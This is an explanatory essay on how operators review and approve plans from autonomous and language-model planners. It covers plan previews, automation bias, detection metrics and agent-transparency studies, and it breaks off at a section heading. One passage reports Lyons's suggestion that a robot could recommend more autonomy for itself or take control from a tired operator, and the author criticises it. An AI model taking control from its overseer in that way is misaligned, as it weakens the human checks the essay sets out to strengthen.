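People also hold assumptions they don't state. The lieutenant may believe that every unlit boat is hostile and not think to mention it when the officer asks for assumptions. But the officer has had similar training and may know where the lieutenant has served. If the lieutenant has spent two years chasing smugglers, the officer can ask what else an unlit boat might be.

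Shared training doesn't always prevent misunderstandings. The commanders in Shattuck and Woods's experiment disagreed about doctrinal terms. But it does give the officer an idea of where to look for misunderstandings. The officer has much less basis for guessing what a planner leaves out, especially if a software update has changed the planner since the last exercise. The language model's fluent English may even lead the officer to assume the planner has general knowledge of the coast that it lacks.

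The lieutenant can also revise an assumption on the spot. Seeing children on deck, the lieutenant would realise that the boat was neither fishing nor hostile, even if nobody had mentioned refugees. The planner would still have to classify it as one or the other. All ten vehicles run the same software, so they would probably make the same mistake, whereas a crew member who disagreed with the lieutenant could say so.

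## Plan previews and what they leave out

A plan preview shows the operator the actions a machine has planned before it carries them out. Like a backbrief, it shows how the recipient has filled in what the order left open. The planner can't list an assumption it has no way to represent, but the operator can look at the planned actions and judge whether they make sense.

The officer's chance of seeing each misreading depends on the form of the preview:

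| Preview | 1600 instead of 0600 | Wrong Karsa | "Fast" read as current speed | Transponders still on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes on a map | Only if the routes carry times | Yes, as a missing zone on the shore | No | No |
| Timetable of vehicles and tasks | Yes | No, it gives only the name | No | No |
| Simulated run | Yes, if it has a clock | Yes, if a drone crosses the village | Only if the simulation includes a fast boat at rest | No |
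| Comparison of two plans | No, both plans share the error | No, both plans share the error | Yes, if the second plan ranks boats differently | No |
| Editable list of steps | Yes | Only if it gives a location | Yes, if a step states the ranking rule | No |

The last column is the same throughout because every preview draws on the faulty maintenance record.

### Maps, timetables and simulated runs

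A planner stores a route as a list of positions and times, so drawing it only requires connecting the positions on a chart. A search of the wrong stretch of coast would be easier to notice than the missing zone around Karsa, because the lines would be in the wrong place.

A map can also show what the vehicles will fail to do. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a display that Fuchs and colleagues designed for supervisors of drone swarms. Dark shading marks the ground a drone has covered, and light shading marks the ground it will cover. Ground it can't cover on its remaining battery stays unshaded. The report gives no test results for this design.

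According to the report, participants in the first of two experiments with IMPACT, the base-defence planner, "made scant use" of the map. They had other information beside the map to help them choose between two plans, so they may not have needed the map. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that the officer will study a map just because it is on the screen.

A timetable sorts the same plan by vehicle and task. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) used one in a user study, with a row for each robot and entries such as "obstacle" and "victim". On the coast, an entry reading "Boat 3: carry report to quay, 1540" would reveal the misheard hour.

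A simulated run takes more work, because the software needs a model of the vehicles and their surroundings. *SHRIMP* (2026), a system for refining robot plans, lets users watch the plan in simulation and then step through it at a high or low level of detail. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a preview in which a transparent figure plays out the robot's upcoming motion. An arm can turn from blue to red if it can't easily reach its target. This helps an operator catch an impossible reach, but the arm would stay blue if it were about to pick up the wrong box and could reach it easily.

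Drawing several moments in one picture saves the operator from watching a replay, but it clutters the view. In a pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), six people saw semitransparent copies of a robot along its path. The copies showed how much space the robot would take up, but they made the scene so hard to read that the researchers left them out of the main study.

### Seeing what the plan gives up

Suppose the software has every place and time right but gives speed more weight than concealment. The drones fly straight along the beach and finish by 0430. On a map this looks like a competent search. The officer is more likely to see the problem if the software changes the weights, plans again and shows both results:

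> Plan A finishes at 0430 and passes 300 metres from the beach.
> Plan B finishes at 0550 and stays 2 kilometres out.

Shaikh and Goodrich built controls, which Cha and colleagues reproduce, for adjusting such weights. An operator balances "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely", for instance by moving sliders or mixing colours, while a map shows the path. In a preference study, people found mixing colours the most appealing and easiest to use. Their preferences don't show whether they would notice if the software chose the wrong weights.

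In the second IMPACT experiment, the screen showed the planner's priorities. It rated plans A and B on four scales: time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. The scale with the most weight came first and was the widest, so an officer could see at a glance that time had the most weight. But none of the scales measured concealment, so an officer who cared about it would again have to notice that it was missing.

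### Steps that an operator can edit

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software in which a language model turns a request into a complete list of steps before calling any tool. Each step has inputs and outputs, and the plan records which steps depend on which. The software can then pause while the operator approves, edits or rejects individual steps.

One of their examples shows what such a list can leave out. A user asks which wind turbines are "operating below industry standards". The plan has six steps: work out the dates, fetch the turbine readings, fetch the wind speeds, look up the standards, analyse the data and write a report. The fourth step returns a threshold of 75%, below which a turbine needs maintenance. This threshold determines which turbines fall below standard. But the software writes the plan before it runs any step, so an operator who approves the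 plan does so without knowing the threshold.

A second approval can solve this problem. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, describe Osprey at work on the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California. A user asked the software to find the widest and narrowest gaps that a set of adjustable magnets had used over three days, then move each magnet between those limits while measuring the beam. The facility requires an operator to approve anything that writes to the control system. Before moving the magnets, the software looked up the limits and put them in its script, where the operator could check them.

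Preparing the experiment took a few minutes instead of several hours. Hellert and colleagues report that it ran successfully, but they don't report a test of how often operators catch a faulty plan.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each approval to a specific target and change, and checking it again before execution in case the preview has gone out of date. It also recommends that software report a name it can't resolve instead of guessing. In the coastal example, radio silence rules out a second approval after launch. The software could instead run all the lookup-only steps before showing the officer the plan, which would then include "avoid Karsa, 15 km inland".

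Letting people edit a plan can also make it worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an assistant based on an older model, GPT-3.5, for six everyday tasks. About half could edit its step-by-step plans. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. Editing lowered the average ratings of the three flawless plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. When the assistant then carried out the plans unsupervised, the share of correct results in one of these tasks, setting an alarm, was 75% with editing and 95% without.

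Editing clearly improved only one of the three flawed plans, and only from 2.0 to about 2.4. That plan put two currency trades in one step, though the assistant could perform only one action per step. Someone reading the plan would see both trades and might approve it, but the assistant would make only one. Most participants trusted the flawed plans whether or not they could edit them.

Even a correct plan can leave an important choice for the execution stage. The plan for a trip to Japan was flawless, but the assistant carrying it out usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The assistant succeeded in 6% of cases when nobody could edit the plan or intervene, and in 23% when people could check each action.

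### One run out of eight

Most previews show one predicted run. An autonomous plan, however, is a rule for many situations. Suppose the coast plan has to allow for fog (70% likely), a landing (20%) and a drone that turns back with a fault (10%). If these invented probabilities are independent, the night can go eight ways:

| Fog | Landing | Drone fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 50.4% |
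| No | No | No | 21.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 12.6% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5.6% |
| No | Yes | No | 5.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 2.4% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.4% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.6% |

A preview of the most likely run covers only about half of what could happen. The two most likely runs together cover 72%, but neither includes a landing. The officer could watch both and approve the plan without learning what the drones will do if the raiders come ashore, even though a possible landing is the reason for the search.

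Each additional event with two possible outcomes doubles the number of runs, so *n* events give 2ⁿ runs and ten events give 1,024. If the order of events also changes what the vehicles do, three events give 16 runs instead of 8.

The software can list the triggers instead:

> Fog: descend to 60 metres.
> Landing: follow the raiders from above 100 metres.
> Drone fault: the nearest drone takes over the sector.

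Three lines are quick to read, but they don't show what happens when conditions occur together. If raiders land in fog, the first two rules contradict each other. A designer could have the software simulate every combination of conditions and show the officer only those in which rules conflict or a vehicle breaks a limit in the order. The wrong Karsa would still pass this check, as it would pass any check against stored limits.

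*Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024) describes an experiment in which people planned a tidying job for a robot. When the robot reached a branch in the plan, it waited for the participant to confirm. The researchers scored each plan by how many objectives the robot met during the run and by the most it could have met. The two scores can differ, so a single run is a poor test of a plan.

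Other uncertainties, such as the wind, involve more than two cases. The software can simulate the plan 100 times with different winds and overlay the routes. It shouldn't average them, because if half the routes pass north of a headland and half pass south, the average route runs into the cliff. A range is safer, such as "reaches the north beach between 0150 and 0430 in 90 runs, and not at all in 4". Rare events may still not appear. For an event with a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that all 100 runs will miss it (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37).

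### Marking what is uncertain

A preview can also mark the parts of a plan that may not go as drawn. Cha and colleagues review several ways of showing uncertainty that researchers have tested:

| Display | Result |
|---|---|
| Blurred icons for objects that may be hostile or friendly | People identified objects better than when the icons also carried probabilities |
| Circles and line thickness for doubtful radar data | People needed fewer attempts to identify a threat |
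| A coloured box around an aircraft that is early or late | Slightly better performance than with text |
| Faint vehicles, hollow circles and written reasons, in IMPACT | Better performance in choosing between two plans |
| Half-transparent squares for a robot's possible losses of energy or other resources | The gain in awareness from showing predicted outcomes disappeared |

The first two displays show what an object is now, so they are weaker evidence about previews. IMPACT is more relevant, but it used all three markings at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Cha and colleagues think it is useful to give the reason for the uncertainty, such as that nobody knows the condition of a particular road. A note on the coast map might read "Fog over north beach: no reading since 2100", and the officer could then send someone to look.

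Success probabilities are less helpful than they seem, because people tend to underweight differences near the ends of the scale. A plan with a 95% chance of success may look much like one with a 99% chance, though it fails five times as often.

### Many vehicles and swarms

With many vehicles, even a fixed plan is hard to read in a single picture because the paths cross. *MAPS-X* (2020) splits the plan into a few consecutive periods and draws each as a separate picture in which no two paths cross. Two vehicles whose paths must cross, for example, need two pictures. A viewer who finds no crossing in any picture knows that the vehicles won't collide.

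Keeping a preview simple can change the plan. A robot may wait for another to clear a corridor, which takes longer but lets the preview use fewer pictures. Finding such plans is also NP-hard in the size of the environment, according to *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022), so no known method stays fast on every large map.

In a swarm, each vehicle follows local rules, such as keeping a certain distance from its neighbours, and together these produce the movement of the group. A gust in the first minute can change which drone ends up where, even if the group still covers the coast. A preview that drew a path for each drone would therefore suggest more precision than the software has. A designer can show coverage, density or an outline of the group instead. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes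 a system in which the user draws the density wanted in each area, and the display tracks the vehicles as they spread out to match it. If the software simulated the vehicles' movement before launch, the officer could compare the drawing with the prediction.

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, compared two displays of four swarms, each with 200 simulated drones searching for the best site to move to. One display drew every drone. The other drew one icon per swarm, with shading for how many drones were still exploring, favoured a site, had committed to it or were moving there. The 56 participants answered questions while they worked:

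| Questions about | Every drone drawn | One icon per swarm |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening | 58.6% correct | 91.7% correct |
| What it means | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| What will happen next | 65.5% | 89.9% |

The gap is large, but the two displays were tested in separate evaluations at different universities, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Many of the questions also concerned the whole swarm, such as whether support for a site would fall, which suits a display of totals. The average value of the sites that participants chose did not differ significantly between the two displays. Both groups supervised swarms already in motion and did not check a plan before launch.

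Other research that Roundtree and colleagues review gives mixed results. A display that predicted each vehicle's position 20 seconds ahead made up for communication delays. Abstract displays did worse than displays of individual vehicles when operators had to send a swarm somewhere and keep it away from something else, which is what the officer has to do with Karsa.

An outline drawn around the outermost drones could enclose the village of Karsa even if they all passed on either side of it. A density map can instead understate the risk. If each of the six drones independently has a 2% chance of entering Karsa's airspace, a map of where a typical drone goes would shade the village very faintly. The officer needs to know the chance that at least one drone enters, which is 11% (1 − 0.98⁶).

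## How well operators find errors in a machine's plan

An officer can look at a plan that contains a visible error and still approve it. To measure how often this happens, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong proposals and record which ones they accept.

### Hit rate, correct rejection, sensitivity and bias

The hit rate is the share of correct machine proposals that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. An operator who approves every proposal without reading it has a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero.

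Suppose a planner produces 200 plans, of which 150 (75%) are right and 50 are wrong. An officer accepts 80% of the right plans and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 120 + 30 = 150 correct decisions, or 75%, which is no better than approving every plan. With a new display, the officer accepts 90% of the right plans but still rejects 60% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy rises to 82.5%, but the officer still approves 20 wrong plans.

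Psychologists use two further measures. Sensitivity describes how well someone tells right plans from wrong ones, and bias describes how far they lean towards accepting or rejecting whatever they see:

> sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(1 − correct rejection rate)
>
> bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(1 − correct rejection rate)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means the officer accepts wrong plans as often as right ones. A negative bias means the officer leans towards accepting plans.

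With the new display, sensitivity rises from 1.09 to 1.53 and bias moves from −0.29 to −0.51. The officer has become better at telling the plans apart and also readier to accept them. For wrong plans the two changes cancel out. If the officer kept the higher sensitivity but accepted only 80% of right plans, as before, the correct rejection rate would rise to 76%:

| Officer | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Correct decisions | Wrong plans approved, out of 50 |
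|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50 |
| Old display | 80% | 60% | 75% | 20 |
| New display | 90% | 60% | 82.5% | 20 |
| New display, less ready to accept | 80% | 76% | 79% | 12 |

Sending drones over the village by approving a bad plan would be worse than losing a few minutes on the quay by rejecting a good one. The officer might therefore prefer the last row, even though its overall accuracy is lower than that of the row above.

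### Thirty pilots and a storm over Texas

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how a computer's proposal changes what people consider before they decide. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each decided what four flights should do about bad weather ahead. They had maps of the current weather and of the forecast for an hour later. Layton and colleagues assigned them at random to three versions of the planning software:

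- With drawing tools only, the pilot clicked on points along a route and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and altitudes.
- With proposals on request, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- With automatic proposals, the pilot had all these tools, and a route from the computer was already on the screen when the case opened.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. The figures here are for the pilots.

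In the third case, the computer made a poor proposal. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. It treated the forecast as certain, but summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have closed the gap. A western route was safer. Pilots who asked for a route with no turbulence or rain also got the eastern one, while those who allowed a little of each got the western one.

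| Version | Worked out routes in more than one direction | Chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing tools only | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Proposals on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic proposals | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. Four of the ten pilots who used that design accepted the plan, compared with one of ten in the other group. If the design had made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 30% of the time.

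The first case, in which every pilot went north of a storm, gives stronger evidence that proposals influence people. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 flew it. Only two of the ten pilots with drawing tools chose the same route, and six stayed farther from the storm. Four of those ten had also drawn routes on both sides of the storm, which none of the other 20 did. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Both routes were reasonable, however, so following the computer did no harm.

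Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what each version made pilots look at. To draw a route, pilots had to pick each next point on an enlarged map, where they could see how close the shorter leg came to the storm. Some wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved north. Most of the pilots who were shown a proposed route saw a finished line on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic proposals would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not foreseen it in this case, where they had overlooked the uncertainty themselves.

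The pilots who accepted the poor route over Texas were still working on the problem themselves. Nearly everyone with automatic proposals also worked out an alternative. Several produced the western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then accepted the computer's route without asking what would happen if the forecast for that route was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. The pilots also had some reason to trust the computer, because everyone saw the cases in the same order and it had already made two sound proposals in a row.

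An officer who asks for a second plan could make the same mistake, for example by rejecting the second plan because it gets the drones home late and approving the first, which crosses the village. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this because it doesn't tell a designer what to change.

### Advice that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) looked for it in a simulated military task. Eighteen people decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. The software either organised the information for them or recommended a choice, and it was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When it was right 80% of the time, its errors harmed people's decisions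 more if it recommended a choice than if it only organised the information. When it was right 60% of the time, its errors harmed decisions in both cases.

Gegoff and colleagues (2025) studied people choosing between uncrewed vehicles, a task closer to the officer's. Recommendations made their decisions faster and more accurate, but made them worse at telling accurate system information from inaccurate.

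These two results can occur together if the machine is usually right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner is right 90% of the time. A careful reviewer who accepts 80% of its right plans and rejects 60% of its wrong ones makes 78% of decisions correctly. A trusting reviewer who accepts 97% of the right plans and rejects only 15% of the wrong ones makes 89% of decisions correctly, but has lower sensitivity (0.84 instead of 1.09) and lets through more than twice as many wrong plans. An evaluator who recorded only speed and overall accuracy would prefer the trusting reviewer.

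### Flawed plans that people trusted

Automation bias needn't involve time pressure or experts. In the experiment by He and colleagues, half of the language-model assistant's six plans for everyday tasks were flawed. Before the assistant carried out each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, the answers were as follows, with a range where two groups differed:

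| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Set an alarm | Sound | 94–97% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 84–87% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% |
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 80–89% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% |

People trusted 87% of both the sound plans and the flawed ones, averaged over three tasks each. If trust counts as acceptance, they correctly rejected 13% of the flawed plans, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones, was about zero.

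Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks, because the assistant can sometimes succeed with a flawed plan. He and colleagues counted a plan as flawed if experts gave it less than full marks. When the assistant worked unsupervised, it paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of cases. Trusting the currency plan was a clearer failure of judgement, since at least 80% trusted it even though it never worked for anyone who couldn't edit it.

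People judged the assistant's outcomes somewhat more accurately than its plans. About 65% judged correctly whether the outcome was right, compared with 50% for the plan. The exception was the trip to Japan, which the assistant usually got wrong and for which only 28% to 42% of participants judged the outcome correctly.

People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging outcomes, and not clearly better or worse at judging plans. A unit therefore shouldn't assume that an officer who uses such software every day will find its errors more easily than a newcomer.

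### What one scientist caught

Experiments of this kind fix the number of wrong plans in advance. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) instead counted errors in real work. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three sessions of X-ray measurements at a laboratory in New York State. A lead agent turned the scientist's requests into tasks for specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew the figures. Another AI system later read the messages and recorded who introduced each error, who caught it and who fixed it.

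| Session | Specialist agents' errors that the scientist caught | Lead agent's errors that the scientist caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 24 (12%) | 12 of 53 (23%) |
| 2 | 8 of 64 (12%) | 4 of 73 (5%) |
| 3 | 15 of 57 (26%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |

The agents caught most of the rest, including many of their own errors. These percentages are not correct rejection rates. The scientist's share may look too low because agents may have corrected some errors before the scientist could see them, and too high because errors that nobody noticed aren't counted. The rise from 12% to 26% can't show that the scientist improved, because there was only one scientist and the three sessions had different aims. The records are also imperfect, as a human who checked 21 of the correction histories agreed with 18.

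The kinds of error are more informative than the percentages. Agents could often find a cause by reading code and logs, while the scientist knew what the result ought to look like. In the third session, the scientist noticed from a plot that the measurement points lay on a 0.05 mm grid, although the minimum step was supposed to be 0.01 mm. The lead agent had already confirmed the setting, which was stored correctly but had no effect because another agent had implemented it incorrectly. The scientist also saw, on another occasion, that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of crystal structure.

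The agents also caught mistakes by the scientist, who once gave them a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. The same kind of check might help an officer who says "1600" when the raiders are due before dawn.

### Errors that leave nothing to see

The scientist made the discoveries after noticing something odd in a figure. A reviewer has no such starting point when something has been left out, such as the missing zone on the shore at Karsa.

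Looking for an omission also demands more of the officer. To find a visible fault, the officer compares each item on the screen with what he or she meant, and is done when the items run out. To find an omission, the officer has to remember everything that ought to be there and look for each thing, and can't tell when the list is complete. The plan on the screen may also affect what the officer remembers. An officer who sees six well-spaced search routes may start thinking of the job as coverage and forget about the village.

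The itinerary for Japan required a search of this kind. The request named several sights, a date for one of them and a price limit for hotels. An itinerary can look complete and still break one of these conditions, so the reader has to check it against the request. When people edited the plans, they used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times. This may be because it is easier to object to a step than to think of a missing one, but adding a step also takes more typing.

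None of these studies compared omissions with visible faults of equal importance, so the size of the difference remains unknown.

Designers can turn some omissions into visible faults by setting the order beside the plan:

| The order | What it changed in the plan |
|---|---|
| Search the coast from the lighthouse to the river mouth | Six drone routes |
| Give priority to fast boats | Boats ranked by current speed |
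| Keep radio silence | Listed transmitters off |
| Stay clear of Karsa village | Nothing |
| Report by 0600 | Boat 3 reaches the quay at 0540 |

The officer can notice the word "Nothing". The software can fill in the second column by planning with and without each part of the order, as it could for the keep-out zone alone. But the table only has rows for what the officer said, so it has no row for a possible landing.

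### Planning first

An officer who has already thought about the job can compare the machine's plan with their own ideas. This might help, since the pilots who drew their own routes paid more attention to the uncertain forecast.

Pilots who plan unaided can also choose worse routes. In the second case, four of the ten pilots with drawing tools went south of a storm, compared with one of the other 20. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer because of headwinds, and three pilots with drawing tools had not looked at the winds. Over Texas, one pilot drew a route around the whole storm that used 24% more fuel than the western one. Another chose the poor eastern route without any help from the computer, by picking one leg at a time and never comparing the two directions.

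The experiment did not test software that made pilots plan first and then showed them a proposal. The officer could try a short form of this. Before seeing the plan, he or she would take a blank chart and mark the village, the most likely landing beach and the place where the report should arrive, which might take a minute. The software would then lay these marks over its own plan, and the mark on the shore at Karsa would have no zone around it.

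### Letting the machine criticise

The roles can also be reversed, so that a person makes the plan and the machine looks for faults in it. Layton and colleagues suggest that software could warn a pilot whose route might come too close to a developing storm. Such a warning might have stopped the pilot who chose the eastern route one leg at a time.

A critic that shares the planner's false assumption would be less useful. If the warning system also treated the forecast as certain, it might not flag a gap between two storms. In the coastal example, however, a mistaken critic can still expose a misreading. Suppose the officer draws a keep-out zone around the village and the software warns that "the zone is 15 km from Karsa". The warning is wrong, but it shows the officer which Karsa the software is using. If the software had drawn the zone itself, the officer might never have found out.

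This works only if the officer reads the objection and doesn't simply move the zone inland. People can show automation bias toward a machine's criticism too. This approach also leaves the planning to the officer, and drawing routes for ten vehicles would take far longer than drawing a few zones.

As a compromise, Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could offer the best route in each direction, so the pilot has to choose between them. They warn that people may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or not notice that one of them is poor. The pilots who compared two routes over Texas and still chose the worse one show that the comparison needs some structure.

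### Checklists and second reviewers

A checklist can supply that structure by making the reviewer apply the same tests to every option. Several pilots rejected the western route because of turbulence but did not ask whether storms might close in on the eastern one. A list with "turbulence", "distance from storms" and "what if the forecast is wrong?" would have made them check both routes for both problems. For the coast, the list might include "Which places must the vehicles avoid, and can you see each zone?"

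Checklists suit omissions because they reduce what operators have to remember. They can't cover an omission that nobody foresaw, and ticking a box doesn't guarantee understanding. A "winds checked" item would have prompted more pilots to look at the wind map, but Layton and colleagues found that a number of pilots couldn't interpret the charts.

A second reviewer may think of something the first forgot. Layton and colleagues propose that flight crews and dispatchers review each other's routes. If two officers each catch 60% of wrong plans and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The real gain would probably be smaller, because both look at the same screen, which doesn't show either of them what the plan omits. The second officer would add more by marking up a blank chart before seeing the plan.

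### Planted errors

Reviewers may also stop looking because they rarely find anything. Airport security services deal with this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The screener has to report each one, and the software then shows that it was a test.

The coast software could do the same with plans. If 1 plan in 50 is wrong and an officer reviews ten a night, a real error comes up about once in five nights. One planted error a night would give the officer a reason to keep reading. It would also let the unit measure how often the officer catches errors, which it can't do from ordinary records because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. If the officer caught 18 of 30 planted errors, the measured correct rejection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 78%.

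The unit would also have to measure the hit rate, the share of good plans the officer accepts. An officer who expects traps may start rejecting good plans, which shifts bias without improving sensitivity. If correct rejections rise from 60% to 75% while the hit rate falls from 80% to 66%, the officer is no better at telling good plans from bad ones than before.

The test also covers only the errors that its designers think of. They would probably plant a wrong deadline or a missing zone, but they would be less likely to plant a rule that ranks boats by current speed, since they might have written that rule themselves and believe it is correct. If an officer approves a plan with a planted error, the software must withdraw it before any vehicle receives it, because otherwise the test could cause an accident.

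## Whether showing the machine's reasoning helps

Planted errors show whether an officer is still reading the plans, but they don't make a real error easier to see. To do that, designers have tried showing the machine's reasons and forecasts beside its plan, an approach researchers call agent transparency. A line such as "Karsa: hamlet, 15 km inland" would save the officer from having to notice a missing zone. Researchers have mostly tested transparency by varying how much explanation people see when they accept or reject a machine's advice.

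### Plans, reasons and forecasts

Many of these experiments follow a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. They started from a theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. A fighter pilot perceives three enemy aircraft, understands what their positions mean and projects whether they will attack. The SAT model sorts what an operator needs to know about a machine in a similar way:

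| Level | What the operator sees | Coast example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals and proposed actions | "Six drones search from the lighthouse to the river mouth. Report due 1600." |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it has taken into account | "Boats ranked by current speed. The Karsa zone is 15 km inland and affects no route." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "The ferry will probably be the first boat inspected. Effect of fog on drone speed unknown." |

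The misheard hour appears at level 1, and the wrong Karsa and the rule about speed appear at level 2. Level 3 gives the officer another chance to catch the rule, because it forecasts what the rule leads to. An officer who skimmed past "ranked by current speed" might still notice the ferry in the forecast.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, rather than all three levels. On the coast, leaving out level 2 would hide the location of the Karsa zone.

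They also made two predictions that later experiments could check. They expected workload to rise with the amount of information, because the operator has more to read, although software could offset part of this by doing calculations for them. They also expected trust to fall in some cases, because a good explanation should make people trust an unreliable machine less.

Joseph Lyons had proposed a broader list in 2013, which Bhaskara (2017) summarises in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department. Under Lyons's proposal, a robot should convey its purpose, its current task, how it analyses information and how it senses its surroundings. It should also show what information it has about the operator, including who is responsible for which task and whether the operator is tired or distressed.

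Lyons's point about analysis could help with the transponders, the one misreading that no preview exposed. In his example, a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors, and an operator who knows this can take over if someone has tampered with the sensors. If the coast software printed "transmitters listed from the maintenance record", an officer who had heard a mechanic complain about that record would have a reason to send someone to the quay.

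His advice on tired operators is harder to apply to a confirmation step. He suggests that a robot could recommend more autonomy for itself, or take control if the operator's condition creates a danger. A tired officer would then check less of the plan when a second officer was most needed.

### Three wrong recommendations in eight

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment closest to a test of whether people catch misreadings. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a planning agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice, and the participant picked one. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made plan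 A wrong.

Before each mission, according to Bhaskara, participants watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages, two of which were relevant to the choice. The simplest display then showed only a basic plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". A fuller display added the agent's reasons, both as text and as a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also marked what was uncertain, using see-through wedges and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

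| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the size of each increase, so the rates in the top row come from subtraction. The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted for five correct recommendations and three wrong ones. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time, slightly less often than participants who saw the plan alone.

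Adding reasons helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Adding notes about uncertainty made no reliable difference to how often they accepted good advice, but it raised correct rejection by another 14 points. Bhaskara concludes that these notes encouraged people to question the agent. General suspicion can't explain the result, because people would then have rejected more good plans too. Their sensitivity to the difference between good and bad plans, calculated from these averages, rose from about 0.8 with the plan alone to 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty.

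It isn't obvious why a note about fog would help someone notice a conflict with the commander's intent. The note may have made people less hasty to approve and prompted them to check their messages again, but the published rates can't show whether they checked.

Participants took about as long to decide with each display, and their workload did not rise with transparency, by their own ratings or by an objective measure. These results contradicted Chen and colleagues' prediction. One possible explanation is that reading the reasons replaced the work of comparing the vehicles, which participants had to do themselves when they saw only the plan.

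Participants trusted the agent's choice of plan more when they saw the fullest display than when they saw the plan alone. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change, which Mercado and colleagues had expected because the information shown in support of a plan was always accurate, even when the plan was wrong.

On the coast, the line "ranked by current speed" would also conflict with something the officer knows. Mercado's participants had just read the relevant fact in a message, but the officer may never have put it into words and would have to recall it while reading about something else.

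### When more information did harm

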